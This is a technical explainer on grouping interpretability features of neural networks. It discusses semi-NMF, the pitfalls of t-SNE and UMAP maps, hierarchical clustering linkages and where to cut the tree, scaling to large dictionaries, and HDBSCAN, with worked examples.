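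Semi-NMF keeps the constraint on only one of the two tables. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, apply it to the MLP layers of language models, the layers in which individual neurons process each token separately. They collect the neurons' activations in a table A, with one column per token, and approximate it as

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z describes a component as a combination of neurons, with positive or negative weights. Y contains only non-negative numbers, which record how much of each component is present on each token. The updates, which Ding, Li and Jordan published in 2010, are

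Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ)⁻¹

Y ← Y ⊙ √( [(ZᵀA)⁺ + (ZᵀZ)⁻Y] / [(ZᵀA)⁻ + (ZᵀZ)⁺Y] )

where M⁺ keeps the positive entries of a table M and M⁻ keeps the sizes of the negative ones. The first line is ordinary least squares. The second again multiplies by a non-negative ratio, so Y stays non-negative. Shafran and colleagues then keep only the largest few per cent of the weights in each column of Z, so that each component involves few neurons. (They describe drawing the starting values of Y from a normal distribution, which would make about half of them negative. The starting distributions for Y and Z were probably swapped in the text.)

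To use the method on a dictionary, one would put the decoder vectors in the columns of A. Each feature would then get a short column of non-negative loadings in Y, and these columns could be clustered. Being able to run the calculation does not guarantee that the decoder vectors contain groups to find.

Shafran and colleagues use semi-NMF instead of an SAE and also build a hierarchy with it directly. They factorise the activations, then repeatedly factorise the resulting components at smaller ranks. On sentences about units of time, GPT-2 Small's components for particular weekdays merged into components for the middle and end of the week, and then into a general one for days. A component can contribute to several broader ones, whereas each group in a dendrogram has a single parent.

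They also tested whether related components share neurons that affect the model's output. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the neurons common to all seven weekday components raised the model's scores for every day's name by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to one day raised the score for that day and lowered most of the others. This is good evidence for one family of concepts, chosen because its structure is obvious. Their benchmarks used fewer than 500 components, far fewer than the features in most SAE dictionaries, and they left larger ranks to future work.

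### How t-SNE and UMAP place the points

A person can't look at 50 loadings at once, so the drawing step reduces each feature to a point on a flat map. t-SNE begins by turning distances into probabilities. For features i and j, with lists of numbers xᵢ and xⱼ, it computes

pⱼ|ᵢ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

This is the chance of picking j as a neighbour of i if nearer features are more likely picks. Each feature has its own width σᵢ, which the algorithm sets from a number called the perplexity. At a perplexity of 30, it adjusts σᵢ until the probabilities around feature i are as spread out as a choice among 30 equally likely neighbours. The width is small where features are crowded and large where they are sparse. Averaging the two directions gives one value per pair, for n features:

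pᵢⱼ = (pⱼ|ᵢ + pᵢ|ⱼ) / 2n

On the map, where feature i has the position yᵢ, the corresponding value is

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

This formula falls off more slowly with distance, which leaves room to spread out groups that would otherwise crowd together. t-SNE then moves the points to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of values:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ≠ⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

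Neighbours in the data that are drawn far apart on the map have a large pᵢⱼ and a small qᵢⱼ, which adds a lot to this sum. Pairs that are far apart in the data have a pᵢⱼ close to zero and add almost nothing, whether the map puts them a moderate or a great distance apart. Like NMF, t-SNE has many local solutions, so different starting positions can give different maps.

UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours and arranges the points in a flat layout to preserve those links. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) describe UMAP and t-SNE as systems of forces in which neighbours attract one another and all points repel. UMAP's attraction is stronger, so its clusters are tighter and look more distinct. De Bodt and colleagues consider most other differences between the methods unimportant. On a map of 485,900 paragraphs from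 the Simple English Wikipedia, UMAP separated the large topics more clearly, while t-SNE emphasised subtopics such as individual countries. The choice of method could therefore change how many groups a reader thinks there are.

### What the map shows

Near neighbours are the most trustworthy part of a t-SNE map. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed earlier evaluations and concluded that t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for judging distances between points or clusters, the separation of known classes, or cluster density. PCA is better for those tasks.

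Even the distances between neighbours on a map need checking. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues used UMAP to map SAE features of Gemma-2-2b. Two features about music albums were each other's nearest neighbours in the original space, but the map misrepresented how close they were. An item that belongs between two groups may also end up inside one of them. De Bodt and colleagues give the example of a genetic map on which a child of parents from different continents can appear within one parent's cluster. A feature active in two topics, like the dates feature above, could similarly appear within one topic's cluster.

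The size of a group on the map means very little, because t-SNE sets the width σᵢ separately for each point, which evens out differences in density. In *t-viSNE* (2020), three artificial clusters with different spreads appeared at roughly the same size. A small, tight family of features for one monument may occupy as much of the map as a loose collection about law.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows why the gaps between groups in a t-SNE map mislead. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance in the data multiplies each term in the numerator and denominator of pⱼ|ᵢ by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²). This factor cancels, so the probabilities and the map stay the same. For example, suppose that features in the same group are at distance 1 and features in different groups are at distance 3. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes these distances to about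 10.05 and 10.44. The distance between groups was three times the distance within them and is now only 4% larger, yet t-SNE has exactly the same solutions for both datasets.

Feature dictionaries may well be close to the second case. Most pairs of decoder vectors in a large dictionary are nearly perpendicular, so most of the distances between vectors are almost equal. After scaling to length 1, a perpendicular pair is 1.41 apart and a pair with a cosine of 0.2 is 1.26 apart. Islands on a t-SNE map of such vectors could reflect real but slight differences. Bergam and colleagues allow that ignoring a constant in the distances may help to filter out noise, so the islands are not necessarily false. But the map doesn't show how strong the grouping is. Gorton found clear boundaries between families of InceptionV1 features on a UMAP map, so those boundaries are open to similar doubt. In experiments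 with UMAP, Bergam and colleagues found much the same weakness, though changing the constant did move its clusters around.

The evidence conflicts on whether t-SNE shows outliers reliably. Jeon and colleagues rate t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for finding them, citing a user study in which people did better with these methods than with PCA. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can't draw a single point further from the rest than about 3.3 times the width of the rest, however isolated it is in the data. In their experiments the ratio was seldom above 0.2. This happens because every point's neighbour probabilities sum to 1, so even a remote point has "neighbours" that attract it. On 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with ordinary users, while PCA kept most of them apart. A feature drawn on its own is therefore worth investigating, but one drawn inside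 a group may still be an outlier. Poupart's remark that many chess features look like outliers refers to a t-SNE plot, and the original distances would be a better basis for it.

A central point can distort a t-SNE map more than a remote one. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters. They then added one point at the average of all the others. It became the nearest neighbour of most of them, and the two clusters disappeared from the map. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point. A feature that fires on almost everything might have a similar effect on a map of features, which is another reason to consider removing very common features or drawing the map both with and without them.

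Misreadings of these maps are common in published work. Of the 136 visual analytics papers Jeon and colleagues reviewed, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP, often for tasks the methods don't support. About 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice, and nearly all omitted settings such as the perplexity. In interviews, three researchers said they used UMAP because reviewers might criticize another method. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) also found that researchers commonly interpreted the distances between clusters on maps that don't preserve them.

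### Cluster first, then colour the map

Running a clustering algorithm on the two map coordinates carries these distortions into the clusters. In the example with distances of 10.05 and 10.44, clustering on the original distances would show that the groups barely differ, while clustering on the map would show two clearly separate groups. In a more extreme case, Bergam and colleagues took 200 points with almost no group structure, whose squared distances were all within about 1% of one another, and produced strikingly different t-SNE maps by changing the distances within that margin.

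A dendrogram built on map coordinates would be even worse, because its heights would be distances on the map. Its upper joins would depend on the distances between islands of points, which are the least reliable part of the map. Running t-SNE from a different starting position could rearrange the main branches even if the features stayed the same.

The opposite error, missing strong clusters, is less of a worry because earlier proofs, which Bergam and colleagues cite, show that t-SNE separates clusters that are compact and far enough apart in the data. We would therefore expect islands in the plot if the features form strong groups, but they might also appear if the groups are weak.

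Researchers in some fields cluster on UMAP output, usually with five to ten dimensions rather than two. De Bodt and colleagues think this practice needs more validation. For their Wikipedia map, they ran HDBSCAN, a density-based clustering algorithm, on the two UMAP coordinates to place topic labels. They warn readers not to use those clusters for further analysis.

It is safer to compute distances from the activation patterns or the NMF loadings, build and cut the tree, and only then draw the map, colouring each point by its group, as Poupart did. Reducing the data beforehand does not make the map's gaps trustworthy. Bergam and colleagues applied PCA before t-SNE and could still produce similar maps from data with very different degrees of clustering.

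A t-SNE map that keeps each cluster together is weak evidence that the clusters are meaningful. If the clustering and the map start from the same distances, they will tend to agree whether or not the clusters mean anything. A mismatch is more informative, since a cluster split across separate parts of the map is a reason to recheck the original distances. In the chess study, Poupart clustered the test samples twice, once by their common features and once by their differentiating features. The two t-SNE plots looked alike even though the cluster assignments were almost unrelated, and Poupart attributes the resemblance to t-SNE itself. Each colour in the plots also stands for five clusters, so two points of the same colour may belong to different clusters.

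A heat map of the distances, with the features ordered as they are along the bottom of the tree, avoids most of these problems. Bergam and colleagues made one for measurements of 2,638 blood cells and another for an altered copy of the data with much weaker clusters. The t-SNE maps of the two datasets looked almost identical, but the difference was obvious in the heat maps and the dendrograms. The two dendrograms had corresponding branches, but the joins in the one for the altered copy fell within a narrow range of heights.

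## Building the dendrogram and cutting it into groups

Once every pair of features has a distance, a researcher chooses a linkage, runs the algorithm to build the tree, and then decides where to cut it. With a very large dictionary, the researcher also has to decide which distances to leave out.

### The algorithm

Suppose a dictionary has five features: M for Monday, T for Tuesday, N for November, S for September and X for XML tags. The distances below are invented, and each is 1 − r, where r is the correlation between two features' activation patterns.

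| | T | N | S | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| T | | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| N | | | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| S | | | | 1.0 |

Agglomerative clustering then works as follows:

1. Put each feature in a group of its own.
2. Find the two groups with the smallest distance between them. This distance is the height of their join.
3. Replace the two groups with a single group containing the members of both.
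4. Use the linkage to work out the distance from the new group to every other group.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until one group is left.

M and T merge first, at 0.2. Step 4 then determines the distance from the pair to N, using the table's distances of 0.7 from M and 0.6 from T. Single linkage takes the smaller, complete linkage takes the larger, and average linkage takes the mean, 0.65. N and S merge next, at 0.3, under all three rules.

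Under average linkage, the distance between the two pairs is the mean of the four distances between their members, (0.7 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.7. X is further than 0.7 from both pairs, so the third merge joins the days and months. X joins last, at its mean distance from the other four, 0.95. The four merge heights are therefore 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.95. Single and complete linkage give the same first two merges, but the last two are at 0.6 and 0.9 under single linkage and at 0.8 and 1.0 under complete linkage.

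*Methods of Hierarchical Clustering* (Murtagh and Contreras, 2011) calls this kind of algorithm greedy because it makes a sequence of irreversible steps. If two unrelated features happen to correlate highly in a small sample, they merge near the bottom of the tree and stay together at every level above.

### One formula for many linkages

Lance and Williams showed in the 1960s that a single formula covers all of these rules. When groups I and J merge, the distance from the new group to any other group K is

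d(I∪J, K) = αᵢ d(I,K) + αⱼ d(J,K) + β d(I,J) + γ |d(I,K) − d(J,K)|

The linkage determines the four coefficients. In the table, nᵢ, nⱼ and nₖ are the numbers of features in groups i, j and k, and n is their sum. The last column gives the heights of the third and fourth joins in the example.

| Linkage | αᵢ | αⱼ | β | γ | Last two joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 0.6, 0.9 |
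| Complete | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.8, 1.0 |
| Average | nᵢ/(nᵢ+nⱼ) | nⱼ/(nᵢ+nⱼ) | 0 | 0 | 0.7, 0.95 |
| Ward | (nᵢ+nₖ)/n | (nⱼ+nₖ)/n | −nₖ/n | 0 | 1.15, 1.19 |

Under single linkage, the formula gives a distance from the M–T pair to N of 0.35 + 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.6, the smaller of the two distances. Changing the sign of γ gives 0.7, the larger. Each update uses only the current distances and the group sizes, so the algorithm never has to go back to the original distances. According to *Hierarchical Aggregation Clustering Algorithms Derived from the Bi-partial Objective Function* (2026), about 20 algorithms now fit the formula or an extension of it.

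### Ward linkage and Euclidean distance

Ward linkage looks at how spread out a group is. It takes the group's centre, which is the average of its members' vectors, and adds up the squared distances from the members to the centre. The cost of merging groups A and B is the amount by which this sum goes up. *ELKI* (2019), a guide to an open-source data-analysis library, gives the cost as

|A| |B| / (|A| + |B|) × ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

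where |A| and |B| are the group sizes and μ_A and μ_B are the centres. For two single features, this is half the squared distance between them. If each activation pattern has an average of zero and a length of 1, half the squared distance is exactly 1 − r, so Ward can start from the same table as the other linkages.

Ward linkage gives merge heights of 0.2, 0.3, 1.15 and 1.19. At the third merge, joining the days to the months gives a height of 1.15, and joining X to the months gives 1.17. The gap is much wider under average linkage, where the distances are 0.70 and 0.95. Ward's gap is narrower because the factor in front of its formula is 1 for two pairs but only 2/3 for a pair and a single feature. Ward therefore adds a lone feature to a small group at a relatively low height, even when the feature has little to do with the group.

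The formula uses centres, which only exist if the features are points in Euclidean space. The overlap distance, for example, doesn't guarantee this. A general dog feature can be at overlap distance 0 from both a poodle feature and a terrier feature, while those two are at distance 1 from each other. No three points in space can have those distances. The Lance-Williams update would still run and produce a tree, but the tree's heights would no longer measure spread.

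A more common mistake is to give the software 1 − r as if it were an ordinary distance, which the program then squares. *Modern hierarchical, agglomerative clustering algorithms* (Müllner, 2011) defines Ward heights as the square root of twice the cost. On that scale, the last two joins should be at 1.52 and 1.54. The unnecessary squaring puts them at 0.96 and 1.11, which makes X look clearly separate when it should be a borderline case. ELKI can report the cost or its square root, so Ward heights from different programs may not be comparable either.

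### What each linkage tends to produce

Single linkage produces chains. In the example, it joins the days to the months at 0.6, the distance between Tuesday and November, although Monday and September are 0.8 apart. In a real dictionary, a feature for dates that fires in texts on many topics could connect several groups that otherwise have little in common. Scikit-learn's developers tested their Python library on images of handwritten digits, which they reduced to two dimensions before clustering. Single linkage put most of the digits into one huge cluster and most of the zeros into a cleaner one. The remaining clusters consisted of stray points around the edges.

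Complete linkage produces compact groups because no two members of a group can be farther apart than the height of its top join. However, one distant pair can keep two otherwise similar groups separate. This is awkward for sparse features because two features that never fire together have a Jaccard distance of exactly 1, so one such pair across two groups puts their join at 1. If most pairs in a dictionary never fire together, much of the upper tree could end up at that height.

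The order of those tied joins would then be arbitrary. Müllner treats any way of breaking ties as valid, so two programs can return different trees and both be correct. Suppose one feature is at distance 0.4 from each of two others, which are 0.6 apart. Under complete linkage, that feature pairs with whichever of the two the program reaches first.

Average linkage is a compromise between single and complete linkage, since a merge doesn't depend on just one close or distant pair of points. In the digits example, it still produced clusters of uneven size, including a couple with very few points. Its merges also depend on the exact distances, whereas those of single and complete linkage depend only on the order of the distances.

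Ward's method tends to produce groups of similar size, and Murtagh and Contreras note that its hierarchies are more balanced than those of other methods, which is often useful. A person browsing a feature dictionary would probably find a balanced tree easier to use than one where single features split off one by one from a huge branch. But the balance comes partly from the method, so evenly sized branches are not evidence that the model's concepts fall into groups of similar size.

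In another comparison, scikit-learn's developers found that Ward linkage worked best on noisy, artificial two-dimensional data. They caution that intuitions from such pictures might not apply to very high-dimensional data, which includes decoder vectors and activation patterns. Average linkage seems a sensible starting point for features, with a Ward tree as a check. If a group appears in only one of the two trees, it may be an artifact of the linkage method.

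Unlike the other linkages described here, centroid and median linkage can join two clusters at a lower height than an earlier join within one of them. If three features are all at distance 1 from one another, centroid linkage merges two of them at height 1 and replaces them with their midpoint, which is only 0.87 from the third. The second join is then lower than the first, so a horizontal cut between the two heights doesn't produce well-defined groups.

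### Reading distances off the tree

The cophenetic distance between two features is the height at which they first join the same cluster. On the average-linkage tree, it is 0.2 for M and T, 0.3 for N and S, 0.7 for any day and any month, and 0.95 for X and any other feature.

The tree replaces ten distances with four heights. Tuesday was closer to November (0.6) than Monday was to September (0.8), but both pairs now have a cophenetic distance of 0.7. For 2,048 features, the tree reduces about 2.1 million distances to 2,047 heights. Among any three features, the two largest cophenetic distances are always equal, a pattern that the original distances rarely fit exactly. Cophenetic distances are never larger than the originals under single linkage and never smaller under complete linkage. The cophenetic correlation measures how well the tree's distances match the originals overall.

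Only the heights of the joins show distance. The left-to-right order of the features is mostly a drawing decision, because swapping the two sides of a join doesn't change the tree. The example has four joins, so it has 16 possible orders. Some put Tuesday next to November and others put Monday next to September, but neither placement means that the two features are especially close.

### Where to cut

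The simplest way to cut the tree is to draw a horizontal line at a chosen height. On the average-linkage tree, a line at 0.5 gives three groups (the days, the months and X), and a line at 0.8 gives two (the four calendar features and X). The same height means something different for each linkage. At 0.65, single linkage has already merged the days with the months, while average and complete linkage have not. Only complete linkage guarantees that the distance between every pair in a group is no greater than the chosen height.

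Alternatively, the researcher can ask for a fixed number of groups, and the program finds a height that produces that number. This is convenient when a person has time to read, say, 50 groups. It works badly when many features are isolated. Asking for two groups in the example separates X and leaves the other four together. In a dictionary with 90 features far from everything else, asking for 100 groups might return each of those 90 as its own group and put all the other features in the remaining ten.

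A third option is to cut at the largest gap between successive heights. Under average linkage the gaps are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.25, so the cut falls between 0.3 and 0.7 and gives three groups. The result can depend on the distance scale. Under single linkage the gaps are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, so three groups and two are tied. Converting the distances from 1 − cos to √(2 − 2 cos) makes the gap for three groups the largest, although the tree keeps the same shape. Almost any tree has a largest gap, even one built from features with no groups. Decoder vectors are mostly about equally far apart, so the largest gap in their tree may be too small to indicate real groups.

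All three methods cut the whole tree at one height, which is a problem when some families of features are tighter than others. Suppose a researcher wants to separate Monday and Tuesday but keep the two months together. The days join at 0.2 and the months at 0.3, so any single cut low enough to separate the days also separates the months. The researcher would have to cut the day branch below 0.2 and the month branch above 0.3.

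People have cut trees this way for decades. Murtagh and Contreras cite a 1972 study of colour terms that picked out clusters at different levels, and a method Lerman published in 1981 for finding significant clusters throughout a hierarchy. HDBSCAN automates a similar choice using the density of the points.

Cutting branches separately gives the researcher much more choice in how to group the features. The example tree allows five groupings if a single horizontal line cuts the whole tree, and six if each branch can be cut at its own height. A perfectly balanced tree of 16 features allows at most 16 groupings with a horizontal line, but 677 with separate cuts. With that many options, it's easy to find one that looks meaningful, so the researcher should fix the rule for cutting before looking at what the features respond to.

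The right level of detail also depends on the task. *Anatomy of Post-Training* uses groups of features to predict what a language model will learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The grouping is meant to undo feature splitting, and very fine groups would leave the split features separate. For groups of features in the model's answers, the predicted changes matched the changes after training with an R² of 0.9. A researcher could use a score like this to compare several cuts, since it does not depend on how tidy the groups look.

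### Similarity thresholds and the self-driving planner

Many studies group features without building a tree. They link every pair of features whose similarity is above a threshold and treat each connected component as a group. A connected component is a set of features that are all linked to each other, directly or through other features in the set, with no links to features outside it.

This gives the same groups as cutting a single-linkage tree. Single linkage merges two groups at or below height h if at least one pair across them is within h. After all such merges, a path of links no longer than h connects any two members of the same group, and no two members of different groups are within h of each other. In the example, a maximum distance of 0.6 links M to T, T to N, and N to S, so Monday (M) and September (S) end up in the same group even though no link joins them directly.

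The self-driving study shows how much the threshold can matter. Gagvani and colleagues linked two features of a driving planner when the correlation between their on-off records reached a minimum value, r, and dropped components with fewer than three features. They tried three values of r on the same 258 features. The second column below gives the corresponding height on the single-linkage tree, 1 − r.

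| Minimum correlation | Height of cut | Groups | Group sizes | Features in no group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 | 238 | 20 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 4 | 64, 36, 34, 27 | 97 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 6 | 43, 29, 27, 23, 3, 3 | 130 |

At 0.20, chains of weak links join nearly everything into one group. Gagvani and colleagues considered this too coarse to interpret and used 0.35 for their main analysis. That level gives four groups, and the scenes that activate them most strongly show slow straight driving, left turns, fast straight driving and right turns. At 0.40, each of the four keeps 67% to 85% of its features. Two new three-feature groups also appear, which must be fragments of the original four because single-linkage groups are nested.

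The four main groups are therefore fairly stable between 0.35 and 0.40. The study reports nothing between 0.20 and 0.35, so we don't know where they start to fuse. Gagvani and colleagues also used greedy modularity maximisation, which needs no threshold and searches for groups with more internal links than chance would predict. It gave 94.3% of the features the same label as single linkage did, so the four groups are unlikely to be just a product of that method.

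It is less certain that the groups reveal much about the planner. Gagvani and colleagues assigned each scene to its most active group and recovered the planned route (straight, left or right) with 98.3% accuracy. The accuracy was 99.8% for straight scenes, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. These figures imply that between 78% and 89% of the scenes were straight, so always guessing "straight" would be right that often. The groups could also be expected to follow the route, because the planner receives it as an input and, in a separate test, the route alone explained 26.1% of the variation in the features, compared with 14.3% for the camera image alone.

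The test of group quality also failed to detect the bad cut. For each group, Gagvani and colleagues took the 50 scenes that activated it most and measured how many shared a route. The single group of 238 features scored 100%, as did each of the four useful groups, so a high score on the top examples does not show that a cut is in the right place.

### The cost of a large dictionary

A dictionary of n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The table shows how this number grows with n and how much memory the distances take up at 8 bytes each. The last column gives the number of distances the algorithm would examine if it searched all remaining pairs before every merge.

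| Features | Pairs | Memory | Distances examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2.1 million | 17 MB | 1.4 billion |
| 16,384 | 134 million | 1.1 GB | 730 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 4 TB | 170 quadrillion |

The nearest-neighbour chain algorithm avoids this repeated searching. It starts at any feature, moves to its nearest neighbour, then to that feature's nearest neighbour, and continues until two groups are each other's nearest. It merges them and continues from the previous step in the chain. Starting at X, the chain goes to N and then S. The nearest neighbour of S is N, so these two merge at 0.3, before M and T have merged at 0.2. Sorting the joins by height at the end puts them in the usual order.

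The nearest-neighbour chain shortcut works for single, complete, average and Ward linkage because, when two mutual nearest neighbours merge, the new group is never closer to a third group than the nearer of its two parts was. Running time then grows with the square of the number of features instead of the cube. *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method* (2011) traces such algorithms to work that de Rham and Juan published in 1980 and 1982. Müllner recommends the chain for complete, average and Ward linkage, and an even less demanding algorithm for single linkage.

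Memory is usually the tighter limit. On a PC with 4 GB, Müllner's tests ran out of memory at about 20,000 points for every linkage except single. An ordinary computer can therefore cluster the 2,048 chess features easily and can manage a dictionary of 16,384. A million features would need about 4 TB just for the table of pairwise distances.

One can avoid storing the table by keeping the features' vectors and recalculating distances when needed. Müllner, in *fastcluster*, provides routines of this kind. A million features with 50 NMF loadings each take up only about 400 MB. Ward suits this approach because it needs only each group's centre and size. Murtagh and Contreras mention that chemists commonly used it on databases of a few hundred thousand molecules. Average linkage also works if the distance is 1 − cos and all vectors have length 1, because the mean distance between two groups is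 then

1 − μ_A · μ_B

and the group averages are again enough. The computer still has to make at least 500 billion comparisons for a million features, which is a large job but not an impossible one.

*ParChain* (2021) saves more time by growing many chains in parallel and storing only some of the distances. It also uses a search structure called a kd-tree to find nearest neighbours faster. Müllner points out that all known fast search methods lose their advantage over checking every point as the number of dimensions increases. The kd-tree might help with features that NMF has reduced to a few loadings, but it would probably do little for decoder vectors with thousands of entries.

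### Workarounds and what they lose

Müllner also shows that changing a single distance in the table can change the tree. An algorithm that starts from a table of distances must therefore read every one to guarantee the right tree. The methods that need much less computation allow some error.

A neighbour graph keeps only the distances from each feature to, say, its 50 nearest neighbours, and the algorithm merges only groups that share a link. For a million features, this leaves at most 50 million distances, or 0.01% of the total. Finding the exact neighbours would still require comparing every pair, so in practice this step has to be approximate too.

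*It's Hard to HAC with Average Linkage!* (2024) proves that average linkage on such a graph takes time proportional to at most m × h × log n, where m is the number of links and h is the number of levels in the tree. A balanced tree of a million features has about 20 levels, but a tree that adds one feature at a time to a single large group has nearly a million, so the method loses most of its benefit. Small datasets may not benefit at all. In scikit-learn's *Agglomerative clustering with and without structure*, clustering 1,500 points with Ward took 0.04 seconds without a neighbour graph and 0.18 seconds with one.

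The graph preserves the lower part of the tree best, since close features usually have a direct link. The upper joins depend on distances that the researcher has thrown away. If each of the five features keeps only its nearest neighbour, the links are M–T, N–S and X–N. This connects the XML feature to the months and leaves the days in a separate piece. Keeping two neighbours per feature reconnects the graph, but it's hard to know in advance how many a real dictionary needs.

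A researcher could first use k-means to reduce a million features to 10,000 centres, then build a tree of the centres, which have only about 50 million pairs. The algorithm places a chosen number of centres, assigns each feature to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its features, and repeats the last two steps. For very large numbers of samples, scikit-learn's *Clustering* recommends a version of k-means that works on small batches.

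Building the tree from k-means centres loses its bottom levels, because each tip is now a group of about 100 features. The researcher can build a small tree inside each group, which means comparing roughly another 50 million pairs in total. However, if k-means puts two closely related features in different groups, they can only join high up in the tree. The result also depends on where the centres start and how many there are, so the researcher again has to choose a number of groups beforehand. K-means also assigns every feature to a centre, even an isolated feature that is far from all of them. When clustering the centres, Ward's method can weight each one by its number of features, so that a centre for three features counts less than one for 300.

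The researcher can also build the dendrogram from the top down, using k-means to split the whole dictionary in two and then to keep splitting each part. Murtagh and Contreras note that this is closely related to a top-down version of Ward's method. Each round of k-means compares every feature with only two centres, so even 20 levels of splitting take far less computation than comparing all pairs of features.

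The first split affects every group below it, and it may be a poor one. In the example, setting X apart lowers the total squared distance to the centres by 1.19, while separating the days from the months and X lowers it by slightly less, 1.17. But if k-means reaches the second division, it will stop there, since every feature is already closer to its own side's centre than to the other. X then stays with November and September until a later split, and no later step can put the days and months back together. Running the first few splits from many starting points and keeping the best result reduces this risk and takes little extra computation.

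A researcher with a narrower question may not need a tree of the whole dictionary. Someone studying how a model represents dates could cluster only the few thousand features nearest to the Monday feature, using the distance between every pair. That tree would be exact for the features in it, but it would miss any relevant feature outside that neighbourhood.

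## Features that belong to no group

An outlier feature appears in a dendrogram as a single line that runs from the bottom of the tree to a join near the top, like the XML feature in the five-feature example. Poupart writes that in the chess dictionary "a lot of features are outliers", but he gives no count.

Poupart describes two kinds of unwanted feature. An example of the first fires mostly on a1, the lower left square of the board. It sometimes fires on a8 too, because the network flips the board when Black is to move. An example of the second fires on almost every square of a board from one line of play and on no squares of an arbitrarily chosen board. Poupart compares features of this kind to lookup tables.

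Either kind could produce outliers. Since each chess sample is a single square, a feature for a1 can only overlap with other features that fire on a1. But if the dictionary has several a1 features, they might form a group for that square instead. Poupart doesn't check whether the unwanted features are the same ones that look isolated in his plot.

Extreme firing rates are another possible source. All 153 of the nearly dead chess features are common features, while 119 of the 177 overactive ones are differentiating features. If one feature fires on a share p of inputs and another on a larger share q, the correlation between their on-off records cannot exceed

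√( p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) )

For p = 0.1% and q = 10%, the correlation is at most about 0.095. Even if the rare feature fires only where the common one does, their distance is at least 0.905, so they would join near the top of the tree. Two rare features can still be close to each other, as can two common ones. Poupart clustered activation strengths after NMF, so this limit does not apply exactly to his tree.

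### How HDBSCAN leaves features out

An ordinary dendrogram gives every feature a place and leaves the reader to decide which ones don't belong. HDBSCAN, which Campello, Moulavi and Sander developed, makes that decision itself. McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, distinguish clustering, which looks for natural groups and may leave points out, from partitioning, which assigns every point to a group. HDBSCAN does the former, in five steps:

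1. For each feature, find the distance to its kth nearest neighbour. This is the feature's core distance, which is small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones.
2. Replace the distance between features a and b with their mutual reachability distance, max{core(a), core(b), d(a, b)}.
3. Build a single-linkage tree from the new distances.
4. Condense the tree. Starting at the root, look at each split and check whether both sides have at least m features, where m is the minimum group size. If only one does, it keeps the identity of the parent group, and the features on the other side "fall out".
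5. Choose the groups that last longest as the distance shrinks. Any feature outside the chosen groups gets the label −1, for noise.

*How HDBSCAN Works*, in the hdbscan documentation, explains that the second step guards against the chaining common in single linkage. The step pushes stray points away from everything else and leaves distances within dense groups unchanged.

For example, suppose three weekday features are 0.2 apart, three month features are 0.3 apart, and every weekday is 0.7 from every month. A seventh feature, for greetings in letters, is 0.4 from Monday and 0.8 from the rest. Ordinary single linkage would add it to the weekdays at 0.4. With k = 2, however, its core distance is 0.8, so its distance to Monday rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The other distances don't change.

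With a minimum group size of three, the split at 0.8 separates only the greetings feature, which falls out. The split at 0.7 separates two groups of three, so it counts as a true split. HDBSCAN then scores each group's stability:

Σ (λₚ − λ_birth)

Here λ is 1 divided by the distance, λ_birth is its value where the group first appears, and λₚ is its value where feature p leaves the group. The weekdays score 3 × (1/0.2 − 1/0.7) ≈ 10.7 and the months about 5.7. Their total of 16.4 is higher than the 9.8 for a single group of all seven features, whose score is counted from λ = 0. HDBSCAN therefore returns the weekdays and the months as groups and labels greetings as noise.

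The result depends heavily on k. At k = 3, the core distances of Tuesday, Wednesday and all three months rise to 0.7, because none of them has a third close neighbour. The six calendar features then all join at 0.7, so neither family forms a separate group at any level.

The word "noise" can also mislead. *Clustering without clusters* (2026), which applies HDBSCAN to recordings of brain activity, warns that a segment labeled as noise is not necessarily a noisy recording. Similarly, a feature that HDBSCAN labels as noise may have a clear meaning.

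### The 2024 test on decoder vectors

Lim, Tantia and Sinem (2024), in *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, ran HDBSCAN on the decoder vectors of SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They used cosine distance and clustered each layer's dictionary separately. In every layer of Gemma-2-2B, HDBSCAN labelled more than 90% of the features as noise. In GPT-2 Small, it grouped at most about 35% of a layer's features, and reached that share in only one layer.

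They had hoped to use the noise label to find features to discard, such as those that fire on the start-of-text marker, but the label was no use for this because nine in ten features carried it.

Some of the groups were very clear, though. One, from the earliest layer of GPT-2 Small, held 17 features for compass directions: four for north, four for south, three for east, five for west and one for northeast. Others covered days of the week and uses of the word "side". Another group held 11 features about cooking. A language model that explained features individually had described some of these as detecting punctuation or numerical values, and the topic became obvious only when the features were side by side. Lim and colleagues picked these examples and did not measure how many other groups were equally clear.

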